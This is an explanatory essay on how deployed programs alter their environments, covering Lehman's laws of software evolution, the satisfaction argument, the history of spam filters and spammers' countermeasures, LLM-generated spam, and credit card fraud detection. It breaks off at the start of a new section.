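# How deployed software and AI systems change the practices they serve, and why they cannot be analysed in isolation

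## What it means for a program to be embedded in a practice

When people use a computer program in a practice, meaning an organised human activity such as lending, sending mail or diagnosing illness, the program becomes part of that practice. Each practice has its own participants, routines and purposes, and the participants adjust to a new program. Borrowers learn what raises a credit score, and senders of unwanted mail reword it until it gets past the filter. After enough of these adjustments, the conditions for which the designers built the program no longer hold, and occasionally the goal they gave it no longer makes sense either. So nobody can establish whether a program will serve its purpose by studying the program alone. Proofs and tests are still useful, but their results depend on conditions that the program will change once it is in use.

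The idea goes back to the early study of software maintenance, especially the work of the engineer Meir Lehman. *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) recounts that IBM asked him in 1968 to investigate how its programmers worked. The programmers measured their productivity in lines of code per day and tests passed, and by those measures it was rising. But Lehman concluded that productivity over the whole life of the product had probably fallen. Most of the money went on changing existing programs. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) puts maintenance at about 70 percent of American spending on programs in 1977, and development at about 30 percent.

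Maintenance is an odd word for this work. A mechanic maintains a worn pump by trying to restore it to its original state, but software does not wear out. In *Evolution in Software and Related Areas* (2001), Lehman and Juan Ramil attribute the deterioration that users sense to changes outside the code that make its assumptions false.

### Two ways of judging a program

Lehman at first attributed the need for endless change to a program's size. But any threshold in lines of code is arbitrary, so in 1980 he proposed classifying programs by how people decide whether a program is acceptable.

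The only test of an S-type program is whether it meets its specification, a statement of what the program itself must do that is precise enough to check it against. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a blog summary of the 1980 paper, gives as examples finding the lowest common multiple of two integers and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A programmer can prove such a program correct, and the proof remains valid. If the customer dislikes the results, they need a different specification and, by definition, a different program.

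An E-type program mechanises a human or societal activity. Operating systems, inventory management and stock trading all belong here, and Lehman later widened the definition to take in any program that addresses a problem or activity in the real world. Users and others with a stake in the activity judge an E-type program by what happens when it runs. The program can therefore meet its specification to the letter and be useless, or violate it and serve everyone well enough. (Lehman also had an intermediate P-type, for problems such as chess, where the rules are exact but any workable program has to approximate. Once people use P-type programs in the real world, Lehman and Ramil argue, these acquire the E-type's need for change, so the contrast between S and E does most of the work.)

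Lehman's classification challenged the school of thought of Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, who treated a program as a mathematical object that the programmer derives step by step from a formal statement of what it should do. Lehman saw the value of this approach but thought it impractical for the industrial software he had watched people build at IBM. He accepted that engineers can divide a large system into parts that are each S-type. But according to Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, those parts take on E-type characteristics as soon as the whole system is running in the world.

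### A program as a model of its own consequences

Every E-type program is a model of the activity it serves. A payroll program represents employees, hours and pay, and a lending program represents borrowers. The model is finite, but the activity has no definite limit to its properties, so the designers have to leave almost everything out. Lehman and Ramil insist that each omission is an assumption that the omitted feature will not matter, and that this assumption is as real as any the designers wrote down.

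Once a program is running, it becomes part of the activity it models. For example, borrowers who apply to a bank with a scoring program go through a different process from the one the designers studied. Lehman wrote in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, as quoted in a blog article of the same name, that the program "has become a part of the world it models" and so, at least conceptually, contains elements that model itself and "the consequences of its execution".

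Hardly any program simulates its own effects. But if omissions are assumptions, a program whose designers never thought about its effects is still built on the assumption that it has none worth counting. Sometimes that assumption is right. A program that prints address labels probably changes very little about the post. For a program that determines which messages reach people, or who gets a loan, it is a strong claim about human behaviour, and the designers have made it by default.

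### The satisfaction argument, and where it breaks

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" gives the field a compact way to write down the reasoning that connects a program to its purpose. The paper starts by separating the environment from the machine. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary of the paper's terms, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine as the computer-based thing that the project will build and connect to that environment.

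A requirement, R, is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification, S, as a restricted form of requirement, with enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. There is usually a gap between R and S, because machines interact with only a small part of the world and customers care about the rest. Domain assumptions, K, fill this gap by stating what must be true of the world outside the program for a machine that meets S to bring about R. Looking back on the paper, Zave wrote that the environment "is the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

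The designer's task is then to show that

K, S ⊢ R

or in words, that R follows logically from K and S taken together. Engineers call reasoning of this form a satisfaction argument, and a set of course slides, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, has the formula under the name of the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

Suppose a gym has twelve exercise machines and wants to help its members avoid queues. The requirement R is that a member who comes at the hour shown on the gym's app finds a free machine. The specification S is that the app shows the afternoon hour that had the fewest people in the previous week. The domain assumption K is that attendance this week will be much like last week's, when four people came at two o'clock, five at three and six at four. Given K and S, the app shows two o'clock, and a member who goes then meets about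 four other people and finds about eight machines free, so R is satisfied.

Now suppose that fifteen members who used to come in the evening begin to follow the app. At two o'clock there are now nineteen people and twelve machines. The code is still correct, and R still follows from K and S, but K is now false because S is in use. The following week the app, using the new figures, shows three o'clock, and twenty people come at three. The week after that, it shows two o'clock again.

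Joining Lehman's observation to Zave and Jackson's formula gives the general version. Write K₀ for the domain assumptions that are true before deployment, and K(S) for those that are true once people are living with a machine that meets S. The designer has proved

K₀, S ⊢ R

and the gym needs

K(S), S ⊢ R.

The first does not imply the second unless every fact the proof relied on remains true after deployment. Studying the changed world and writing a new specification S′ that would work in it is not enough either, because this establishes K(S), S′ ⊢ R, and deploying S′ replaces K(S) with K(S′). The designer has to find a specification that works in the world its own deployment creates. For the gym, one such specification sends five of the fifteen members to each of the three hours. Attendance is then nine, ten and eleven, and everybody gets a machine. An app that shows all fifteen members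 the same afternoon hour cannot achieve this, however current its data.

The dependence of K on S does not by itself mean failure. If only eight members had followed the original app, there would have been twelve people at two o'clock and R would have held. Someone therefore has to measure how strongly people respond.

A defender of formal methods could also fairly object that the designer of the gym's app wrote a bad K. Had K included the statement "fifteen members will come at whatever hour the app shows them", it would have been true whatever the app displayed, and the ordinary formula would have exposed the flaw before anybody installed the app. This is correct, so induced changes do not refute formal reasoning about software. But K now has to contain a rule for how people will respond to a system they have not yet seen, and that rule can change as people learn from experience. For example,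 some members will give up on the app after the second bad week.

### External drift and induced change

Many domain assumptions fail for reasons unrelated to the program. Godfrey and German mention a shop's point-of-sale system that must calculate sales tax differently after a change in tax law. The legislature would have changed the law even if the shop had still been adding up bills on paper. External drift is change of this kind, which would have happened without the system. The crowd at the gym at two o'clock is induced change because it exists as a result of the app.

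The distinction can be hard to apply because it depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. K varies with time as well as with the specification, so the formula should use K(t, S). Induced change is the difference between K(t, S) and what K would have been at the same time t with no system in place. The owner of a deployed system sees only K(t, S), and to the owner both kinds of change look like a program that used to give good results and has stopped.

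Changes that a program causes need different treatment from changes that happen independently of it. When the tax rate changes, a programmer enters the new rate and the till is correct until the legislature changes it again. But when the gym's programmer enters new attendance figures, the crowd moves in response. Updating a system to match behaviour it influences can change that behaviour again.

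Lehman recognised both the changes a program causes and those that arise independently of it. He said, "The moment you install that program, the environment changes", and Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, state that developing, installing and using a system alters both the application and the domain in which it operates. Their diagram of the process shows external drift, which they call exogenous change, as a separate input to the loop. Some changes are surely a mixture of the two. For example, a legislature might adopt a more complicated sales tax because every shop now has a till that can compute it.

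### The laws of software evolution and the uncertainty principle

Lehman is best known for eight laws of software evolution, which he formulated with several collaborators between 1974 and 1996. The first, the law of continuing change, is that an E-type system becomes progressively less satisfactory in use unless people continually adapt it. The related law of declining quality is that the quality of an E-type system will appear to decline as it evolves unless its maintainers rigorously account for changes in its operating environment. Its quality can appear to decline even though the program's unchanged parts run exactly as they did on the first day.

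The feedback law, which is more ambitious, describes the evolution of E-type software as a feedback system with many levels, loops and agents. Users press for new functions, which makes the system grow, while managers who hear of delays and defects hold that growth back. Lehman and Ramil see both forces in the history of OS/360, the IBM mainframe operating system with which the inquiry began. Measured in modules, it grew roughly linearly up to its nineteenth release. The twentieth added far more than any earlier release, and they attribute the instability that followed to excessive positive feedback.

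That story gives a reason why programs keep changing: users, managers and programmers form a loop that ends in a change to the software. The claim that practices change in response to programs is about the other half of the loop, and the release history of an operating system is weak evidence for it.

In the late 1980s Lehman added the principle of software uncertainty, which holds that the real-world outcome of running any E-type program is inherently uncertain and that nobody can know exactly where the uncertainty lies. He argued that the world has unboundedly many properties but a program can account for only finitely many, and every omission is an assumption that might turn out to be false. Neither past success nor a proof that the program meets its specification can therefore guarantee that the next run will satisfy the people who depend on it. Lehman and Ramil illustrate this with control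 software for a particle accelerator whose designers ignored the moon's gravitational pull, and with programs that stored the year as two digits.

The argument is sound as a case against guarantees, but it can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong. Lehman and Ramil grant that the chance of an unsatisfactory result may be small, and they recommend writing assumptions down and reviewing them regularly to make it smaller. Neither of their examples involves anyone responding to the software, and the moon and the calendar would have behaved the same without it. The uncertainty principle covers every way an assumption can fail, and change caused by the software itself is only one of them.

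### How well the laws have stood up

Lehman's laws drew strong criticism from 1974, when he published the first of them. Critics complained that he had not defined his terms precisely or stated his assumptions. They pointed out that his evidence came from one untypical system, OS/360, which IBM had built and marketed in its own peculiar way. Later critics added that the technology was out of date. In 1982 M. J. Lawrence applied statistical tests and reported that some of the laws lacked significant support.

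Lehman and Ramil answered that Lawrence had not dealt with how to apply or interpret such tests on very small data sets, or how to detect qualitative similarities in them. This is only a partial answer, because a sample too small for a test to count against a law is also too small to establish the law. The better reply was to collect more data, which Lehman's group did from 1996 in the FEAST (Feedback, Evolution And Software Technology) projects. Industrial partners supplied release histories for the kernel of ICL's VME operating system, a banking transaction system from Logica and a defence system from Matra-BAe. Data on a real-time system from Lucent also became available.

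The results were favourable on the whole, and uneven in a way that bears on the present question.

| Law | Content in brief | Lehman and Ramil's verdict from the industrial data (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | Without adaptation, satisfaction falls | Consistent |
| II. Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless people work to contain it | Consistent |
| III. Self-regulation | The overall process of evolution regulates itself | Consistent |
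| IV. Organisational stability | The average rate of work stays roughly constant | Still under investigation |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | Growth per release tends to decline | Consistent |
| VI. Continuing growth | Functions must keep increasing to keep users satisfied | Consistent |
| VII. Declining quality | Perceived quality falls without rigorous adaptation | Neither supported nor contradicted |
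| VIII. Feedback system | Evolution is a multi-loop feedback process | Consistent |

They conceded that the terms S-type and E-type still needed formal definition, and five years later Lehman, Wernick and colleagues (2006) proposed a further refinement of the scheme in *Evolution in software systems*. The word "law" was also a problem. In another 1980 paper, Lehman (1980) wrote that the evolution of large programs is clearly not a natural process under immutable laws, because people do the work. He defended the word by arguing that the laws reflect organisational and social forces that an individual programmer cannot alter and has to accept, much as a trader has to accept supply and demand.

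Later research has supported some of the laws less well than the FEAST data did. Godfrey and German report that newer studies cast doubt on self-regulation, organisational stability and conservation of familiarity. They say open-source projects are a particular problem because their releases follow no regular schedule and vary widely in content. Two of those three laws were among the six that had passed in 2001. Godfrey and German do not list continuing change among the doubtful laws.

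Even there the evidence supports less than the law asserts. The FEAST systems were all ones whose owners kept issuing new releases, so the data show that living systems go on changing. They cannot show what happens to users' satisfaction when nobody touches a system, which is what the law is actually about, and the law of declining quality, which comes closest to that question, is the one on which the data were silent. Counts of modules per release also record that programmers changed something without recording why. A till updated for a new tax and an app updated to chase its own crowd would look the same in such a series. Lehman's argument that programs change the practices around them is persuasive as an argument. Evidence on how much they do so, and how fast, has to come from the practices themselves, and it differs a great deal with who is responding:

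- opponents, such as spammers and fraudsters, who gain when the system fails;
- people whom the system scores, such as applicants for a loan, who want a better decision from it;
- people who act on its predictions, like the members of the gym, often with no thought of influencing the system at all;
- users and the organisations that employ them, who rearrange their work around it;
- other automated systems that take its outputs as their inputs, and can react before any person has noticed a change.

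## Spam filters and the senders who respond to them

Email is a good place to study how opponents respond to a program, because anyone can collect spam and several people have archived it for years. For Microsoft's first spam filters, twenty users collected and labelled their own mail by hand. The company trained a filter on this mail and did not update it for many months. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) recall in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* that words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. The filter relied on the domain assumption that future spam would look like the spam in the training set. As more filters came to rely on it, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add, and the assumption stopped being true.

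### How the filter adds up evidence

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known good mail. Suppose that "refinance" occurs in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of good mail. Its presence then multiplies the odds that a message is spam by twenty. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the word adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the message's score. A word that is more common in good mail lowers the score. In symbols,

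score(x) = ln [P(spam) / P(good)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | good)]

where the first term gives the odds before the filter has read anything and the sum runs over the words xᵢ.

The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within good mail, words occur independently of one another. "Refinance" counts for 3.0 regardless of the words around it. This assumption makes the filter quick to train, but it also lets a sender cancel part of the evidence from a word typical of spam by adding a word typical of good mail anywhere in the message.

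The filter blocks a message when its score exceeds a threshold. The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to lose a good message than to let a spam through, and it is usually far worse. If a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam −1 and a lost good message −c, the best threshold is ln [(1 + c)/2]. A threshold of 2 therefore suits somebody who thinks losing a good message is about fourteen times as bad as seeing a spam.

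### The sender's cheapest change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between the filter and a sender who knows how it works. Every change to a message costs the sender something, if only because a garbled advertisement sells less. Delivery is worth V to the sender, who looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the message's spam score to the threshold and makes them only if they cost less than V.

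Take a message that advertises mortgages to people who receive equal amounts of spam and good mail, so that the first term of the score is zero. The word "refinance" adds 3.0 and "free" adds 0.5, so the score is 3.5, above the threshold of 2. Delivery is worth 5 to the sender, but each change to the message reduces that value. The sender could add ordinary words like "Tuesday", each of which lowers the score by 0.8 and the value by 1. Or the sender could break up "refinance" with punctuation, which lowers the score by 2 and the value by 3. The score does not fall by the full 3.0 because odd punctuation is itself some evidence of spam.

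| What the filter does | Sender's best reply | New score | Cost | Sender keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every word | Adds two ordinary words | 1.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Ignores the ordinary words | Disguises "refinance" | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Also undoes the disguise, so that every remaining change costs more than 5 | Makes no change | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the filter ignores the ordinary words, the message still gets through, but the sender's profit falls from 3 to 2. A count of blocked spam would not show this progress. The filter's designers succeed once every way past it costs the sender more than delivery is worth, even if spam can still get through.

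Machine-learning researchers already had methods for data that change over time, a problem they call concept drift. One common method gives recent examples more weight. Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. In the notation of the gym example, they handle K(t), but a spam filter has to handle K(t, S). A filter that tracked drift would eventually stop treating "Tuesday" as a sign of legitimate mail after the word became common in spam. By then the padded messages would have reached their readers, and the filter would still have no model of the sender's next disguise.

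Dalvi and colleagues built an alternative filter that works out the sender's best move in advance. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spams whose easiest successful alteration would produce that message. A mortgage advertisement with two ordinary words added becomes suspicious, because a calculating sender would send it. The unaltered version becomes less suspicious than before, because such a sender would have altered it, so it probably came from a legitimate sender such as a bank.

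They tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with a simulated sender who could add up to twenty words to each spam message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 once the sender had added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware one 164. To imitate drift without an opponent, the researchers also trained both filters on this collection and ran them on a different one. The filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection, so the change of material harmed the ordinary filter far less than the sender's deliberate changes did.

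These figures assume that the sender knows the weight of every word and that the filter's designers know how much every change burdens the sender. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the first assumption unrealistic and showed that a sender without that knowledge can come close to the least burdensome change by submitting test messages and noting which ones the filter blocks. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that spammers did this by opening accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and sending themselves tests until they understood how to beat the filter. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a filter less than one might hope. It is harder for the designers to make up for what they don't know about the sender, because their calculation covers only the kinds of change they thought to list.

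The simulated game did not settle down either when Dalvi and colleagues ran it for many rounds with added words. The sender filled spam with the words that looked most innocent to the filter. The filter retrained and began to treat those words as signs of spam, so the sender dropped them. Once they looked innocent again, the sender went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two values, as the gym's crowd did between two o'clock and three.

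### Filtering a live mailbox

Most early research tested filters on fixed collections of labelled messages. Fawcett (2003) argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that this left out much of the difficulty of filtering "in vivo", meaning on a working account that receives mail over time and belongs to a person who cares about the result. Using one archive of spam and his own legitimate mail from 2002, he estimated that the share of spam in such an account could vary between 67 and 99 percent from week to week. A filter that does best when 80 percent of the mail is spam may not do best at 40 percent.

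The content of spam also changed. The words "Nigeria" and "Lagos" surged in one week of 2002, during a wave of messages asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. In April 2003 spammers sent out a mass of advertisements for playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men, but these soon tapered off. These changes were mostly external drift, since spam would have followed the news and mentioned Christmas in December even without filters.

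Fawcett distinguished this from the second source of change, the contest between spammers and filters. Spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", or put invisible HTML comments inside words so that a person saw "click here" but the filter received fragments. These disguises are the clearest recorded example of a change caused by the filters, because an invisible comment has no use except to mislead software. Fawcett remarked that data miners were not used to treating the source of their data as something that would react. He suggested that they might conceal their methods, build deception into them, or update them faster than the spammers could adapt.

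### Six filters and twelve years of spam

The best long record of the contest between spam filters and spammers comes from SpamAssassin, a free filter whose maintainers publish its rules. Each rule checks for one feature of a message, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or an impossible date, and has a score. If the scores of the matching rules total more than a threshold, usually 5, SpamAssassin classifies the message as spam. Of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release, only 308 remained the following July.

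In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran each of six releases of a spam filter, dating from 2002 to 2009, on the same 2.2 million spam messages, which decoy addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010. This let them see how each release would have handled spam sent before and after it came out. They switched off the rules that consult lists of known spamming computers, because many of the old lists no longer existed, so their results cover only how spammers constructed their messages.

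They first counted how many of the new rules in each release an average message matched. The number peaked in the year of the release and fell afterwards, except for the 2009 release, which was still recent. Then they compared the complete rulesets, defining the best one for each message as the one with the most matching rules. Apart from the oldest release, which had no predecessor for comparison, each did best on spam from the year before it appeared. Release 3.2.0, which came out in January 2007, was the best ruleset for more than 65 percent of the spam of 2006 and for less than 30 percent of the spam of 2007.

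Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers begin to abandon their tactics as soon as a release detects them. The timing of the steep fall doesn't prove this, because the maintainers wrote each release after studying existing spam. Each release would have fitted the previous year's spam best even if no spammer had ever looked at a rule. "Best" also means only the best of six rulesets. The maintainers who wrote the 2009 release had seen the spam of 2007, so their rules could outrank 3.2.0 on a message that 3.2.0 still caught.

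Most individual spamming techniques became rarer after a filter release began to detect them, and some nearly vanished, but others spread.

| Feature of the message | Year a release first detected it | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of a message number from Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
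| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name made of its numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Even these figures need some caution. Guerra and colleagues noticed that the maintainers mainly wrote rules against kinds of spam that had reached about a tenth of the total. A technique picked out at the height of its popularity will tend to become less popular even if nobody writes a rule against it.

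Hotmail's experience gets around this problem, at least for one pair of tricks. In 2003, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 5 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail hid words by writing their letters as HTML codes. Legitimate mail almost never does this to an ordinary letter, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 its share was zero. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke words up with HTML comments or other tags rose from 7 percent to 15 percent. There are many ways to do this, and some are difficult to detect. Both tricks keep a word readable while hiding it from a filter, so a general change of fashion among spammers would not explain why one vanished and the other doubled. A difference in what filters could detect explains it easily. (This is a mild case of displacement, the movement of unwanted activity to wherever a system does not reach.)

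### Techniques that survive detection

Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied the same archive in 2006 and called the two outcomes extinction and coexistence. Irwin and Friedman (2008) repeated their work in *Spam Construction Trends* with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. They classed 51 percent of SpamAssassin's tests as detecting a feature of spam that had gone extinct, close to the original 48 percent. They classed 31 percent as showing coexistence, compared with 13 percent in the original study. In both studies, the remaining tests were too erratic for either label. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which may explain part of the difference.

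Others doubted that spam changed quickly at all. In ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a report to an internet research group on spam, Terry Sullivan tested the common belief that spam is volatile, using about 2,500 spams from two and a half years. He found that it changed "*very* slowly", with long quiet stretches between bursts. He ran SpamAssassin's tests on the messages and reduced the results to two underlying dimensions. According to Guerra and colleagues, the dimension that stayed constant over time held 70 percent of the information and the one that changed held 16 percent. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes a rule about the formatting of message parts that anyone could read, yet it matched 17 percent of a large spam collection and no good mail. The rule was chosen to show that some very successful rules last a long time,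 so it is weak evidence about the typical rule.

An obvious weakness of Sullivan's data is that it came from one person, whose spam may not be typical. Thomas Juntunen told a developers' mailing list that he had run the spam he had saved since late 2000 through SpamAssassin, and that Sullivan had analysed the results. The ASRG group, however, had compared several collections and concluded that people mostly receive the same spam. A more serious problem is that a fixed set of rules can detect only the features its writers already knew about, so a new disguise that matched no rule would not have appeared in the analysis as a change.

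Yet old techniques did survive, and Guerra and colleagues offer a reason. Some spammers rely on old bulk-mailing software or do not know that a trick has stopped working. About 20 percent of spam in 2010 still belonged to a "classical" type, with plain mentions of pills and Viagra, that all six releases detected fairly well. Another type, which the two newest releases caught 99 percent of the time, made up almost half. Sending these messages costs so little that it may be profitable even if only people with poor filters see them. If maintainers delete old rules to make room for new ones, old spam can get through again, so Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old filters with new ones.

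In *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues (2009) report the same unevenness in Storm, a network of infected home computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. They infiltrated the network and collected its message templates. Almost all the templates inserted random words and phrases from dictionaries so that each message could be different. Nine mailings went to so few addresses that the researchers thought they were tests of whether the spam would get past filters. But nearly half of the campaigns used a single template from start to finish, and when Storm sent pictures, every recipient got the same picture until the operators replaced the template. Sixty-five percent of the separate mailings lasted less than two hours, which left little time to adapt anything before the next one.

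Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman ran old and new spam filters on old and new email and found that the age of the email made no material difference to how well the filters performed. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old, and at Hotmail, spammers adapted within a week of deployment to techniques that had worked on a broad range of past data. The researchers could not tell whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were rotating among the same tricks, as the sender in the simulated game did.

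Dalvi's game suggests how Sullivan's slow change and Hotmail's lost week could both be real. The value of getting past a filter depends on how many mailboxes it guards. Getting past Hotmail's filter gave a spammer access to hundreds of millions of mailboxes, which would justify a lot of testing and rewording, while hardly anyone would bother to study the filter of one small company. If so, a filter can work well for a long time in a small trial and fail soon after its owner gives it to everybody, because wide deployment makes it worth attacking.

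Spammers could also respond by sending more of the same messages. If a filter stops nine messages in ten, a sender can reach the same number of people by sending ten times as many. Kreibich and colleagues attribute part of the growth of spam to this, although they did not measure the effect. Spam rose from about 10 percent of all mail in 1998 to as much as 80 percent by 2007. For most people it was no worse than an annoyance, because only a small fraction reached them. The filters worked, but only because people constantly maintained them.

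### How filters changed legitimate mail

Filters changed the conditions for every sender, although in Dalvi's game only spammers alter their messages. A business could have its mail blocked because it had inherited a network address from a spammer. Providers stopped displaying most images stored on the web because spammers used them to carry text that filters could not read, and this affected honest newsletters too.

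The largest change was sender authentication. Email originally let anyone write any address in the "from" line, so a spammer could pose as a shop the recipient had told the filter to trust. Systems such as SenderID and DomainKeys Identified Mail let the receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that almost 40 percent of non-spam email complied with SenderID within about three years of its release in 2004. Spammers had adopted it faster, by registering new domains and authenticating them correctly. This did not defeat the scheme, because its purpose was to identify senders so that filters could learn which domains had a good reputation.

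In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring anyone who sends bulk mail to their users to authenticate it, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep the rate at which recipients report it as spam below a set limit. A charity with a newsletter must now manage its complaint rate, even though it never wanted to deceive a filter. People with no hostile aim commonly adapt in this way wherever a system scores them.

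The "report spam" button also affects what the word spam means. Fawcett defined spam narrowly as unsolicited commercial email from somebody the recipient does not know, and noted that people also used the word loosely for any message they did not want. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, observed that the definitions had become circular, since spam is effective if it evades filters and a filter is effective if it recognises spam. He added that the typical user has no definition more formal than "I know it when I see it". Researchers needed a firmer definition, and Brunton's history *Spam* (2013) describes how they assembled collections of messages to fix the meaning of a term that kept changing.

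In practice, providers let users decide what counted as spam. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had been sent as "spam" or "good", and it trained its filters on their answers. A newsletter therefore becomes spam when enough subscribers grow tired of it, even if they all signed up. People may well want a filter to work this way, but this is a different requirement from stopping unsolicited commercial mail.

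### Spam written by language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier to reword a message. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda studied the use of these models in spam and email fraud for the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. No detector can determine with certainty whether a model wrote a given email, so the researchers calibrated three detectors on messages sent before ChatGPT's launch, which people had almost certainly written. They conservatively estimated that models had produced at least 51 percent of the spam in their data by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get money, the figure was about 14 percent.

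The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using the models to remove errors and polish their English, and had not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that some spam emails appeared to be reworded versions of one another, as if the senders were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. The study can't show how well such testing works, because its data included only malicious emails that Barracuda's systems had detected, not those they had missed.

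In one laboratory test, a language model rewrote spam at a cost of 0.17 cents per email, and SpamAssassin classified up to 73.7 percent of the rewritten emails as legitimate. A much cruder method, replacing words from a dictionary, got at most 0.4 percent through. In the mortgage advertisement example, a disguise that used to cost the sender 3 now costs almost nothing, so the sender keeps nearly 5. A rewording that used to cost 6, and was never worth making, also becomes profitable. Senders who had given up can start again.

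Language models may also make each delivered message more valuable to its sender. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which a program searched the web for details about each person and used them to write a personalised email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and the personalisation cost very little. It is unclear whether bulk advertisers would see a similar gain, since phishing tricks people into revealing information such as passwords, whereas advertisers need them to buy something.

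Besides wording their messages, spammers have to pay for computers to send from, which one supplier rented out for three dollars a month each in 2007, and for domains that are not yet blacklisted. A language model makes neither of these cheaper. Filters that give more weight to the history of the sending address and domain can therefore restore some of the cost that the models removed, but they also make things harder for honest senders who have no history.

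## Fraud detection and where the fraud goes

When a bank blocks a payment, it usually has no record of whether the payment was fraudulent. If it was, the theft never took place, and if it was genuine, the customer paid another way or gave up. Someone who thinks a spam filter has caught a genuine message, by contrast, can look in the junk folder. Banks train their fraud detectors on records that earlier detectors have shaped, so the data would change with the system even if fraudsters did not respond to it. But fraudsters also disguise their payments, as spammers disguise messages, and they can move to a kind of theft that the detector was not designed to find.

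### From payment to label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how a card company's system works, based on the one their industrial partner used every day. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Then a few simple rules, written by hand by investigators, block plainly suspect payments, such as a purchase from an unsecured website. The company authorises the remaining payments within milliseconds, then continues to analyse them.

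The system compares each authorised payment with the cardholder's purchase history, including their average spending and the location of their last purchase, and gives it a score. Some of the score comes from handwritten rules. For example, a payment might score 0.95 if it comes less than an hour after another on a different continent. The rest comes from a classifier trained on past payments, which estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once.

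The payments with the highest scores become alerts. Investigators phone the cardholders, ask about the payments and label them genuine or fraudulent, along with other recent payments on the same cards. At the end of the day the company retrains the classifier with the new labels. If Tₜ is the set of payments authorised on day t, and investigators have time for k alerts, then they check

Aₜ = {x ∈ Tₜ : rank(x) ≤ k}

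where the rank comes from the classifier trained the day before. Yesterday's classifier therefore determines which of today's payments get a prompt label. An earlier paper, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, had already criticised most research on fraud detection for ignoring this and assuming that every payment gets an accurate label straight away.

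The company labels the other payments later. A cardholder may notice a strange payment on a statement and dispute it weeks afterward. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, perhaps a month, the company counts it as genuine. A fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed therefore goes into the training data labelled as genuine.

The prompt labels and the delayed ones cover different mixes of payments. Only about 0.2 percent of the payments in the 2017 study were fraudulent, but with a good classifier, half or more of the alerts may be. A classifier trained on alerts learns to tell frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, and it may do badly on ordinary shopping. The delayed labels include ordinary shopping, but the frauds they cover are several weeks old. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on each set of labels and averaged the two estimates.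 This gave more precise alerts than a single classifier trained on all the labels.

Even precision is hard to interpret on the day. Suppose investigators check 100 cards and find that fraudsters used 40. Precision is 40%, but if fraudsters used 50 cards in total that day, the system found four-fifths of them. Nobody knows about the other ten until their owners complain.

Investigators could get a more representative sample by also checking some payments that look legitimate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to do this, because every call about a legitimate payment takes time away from investigating a likely fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless studies ways of choosing payments for investigators to label.

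### Payments whose outcome nobody sees

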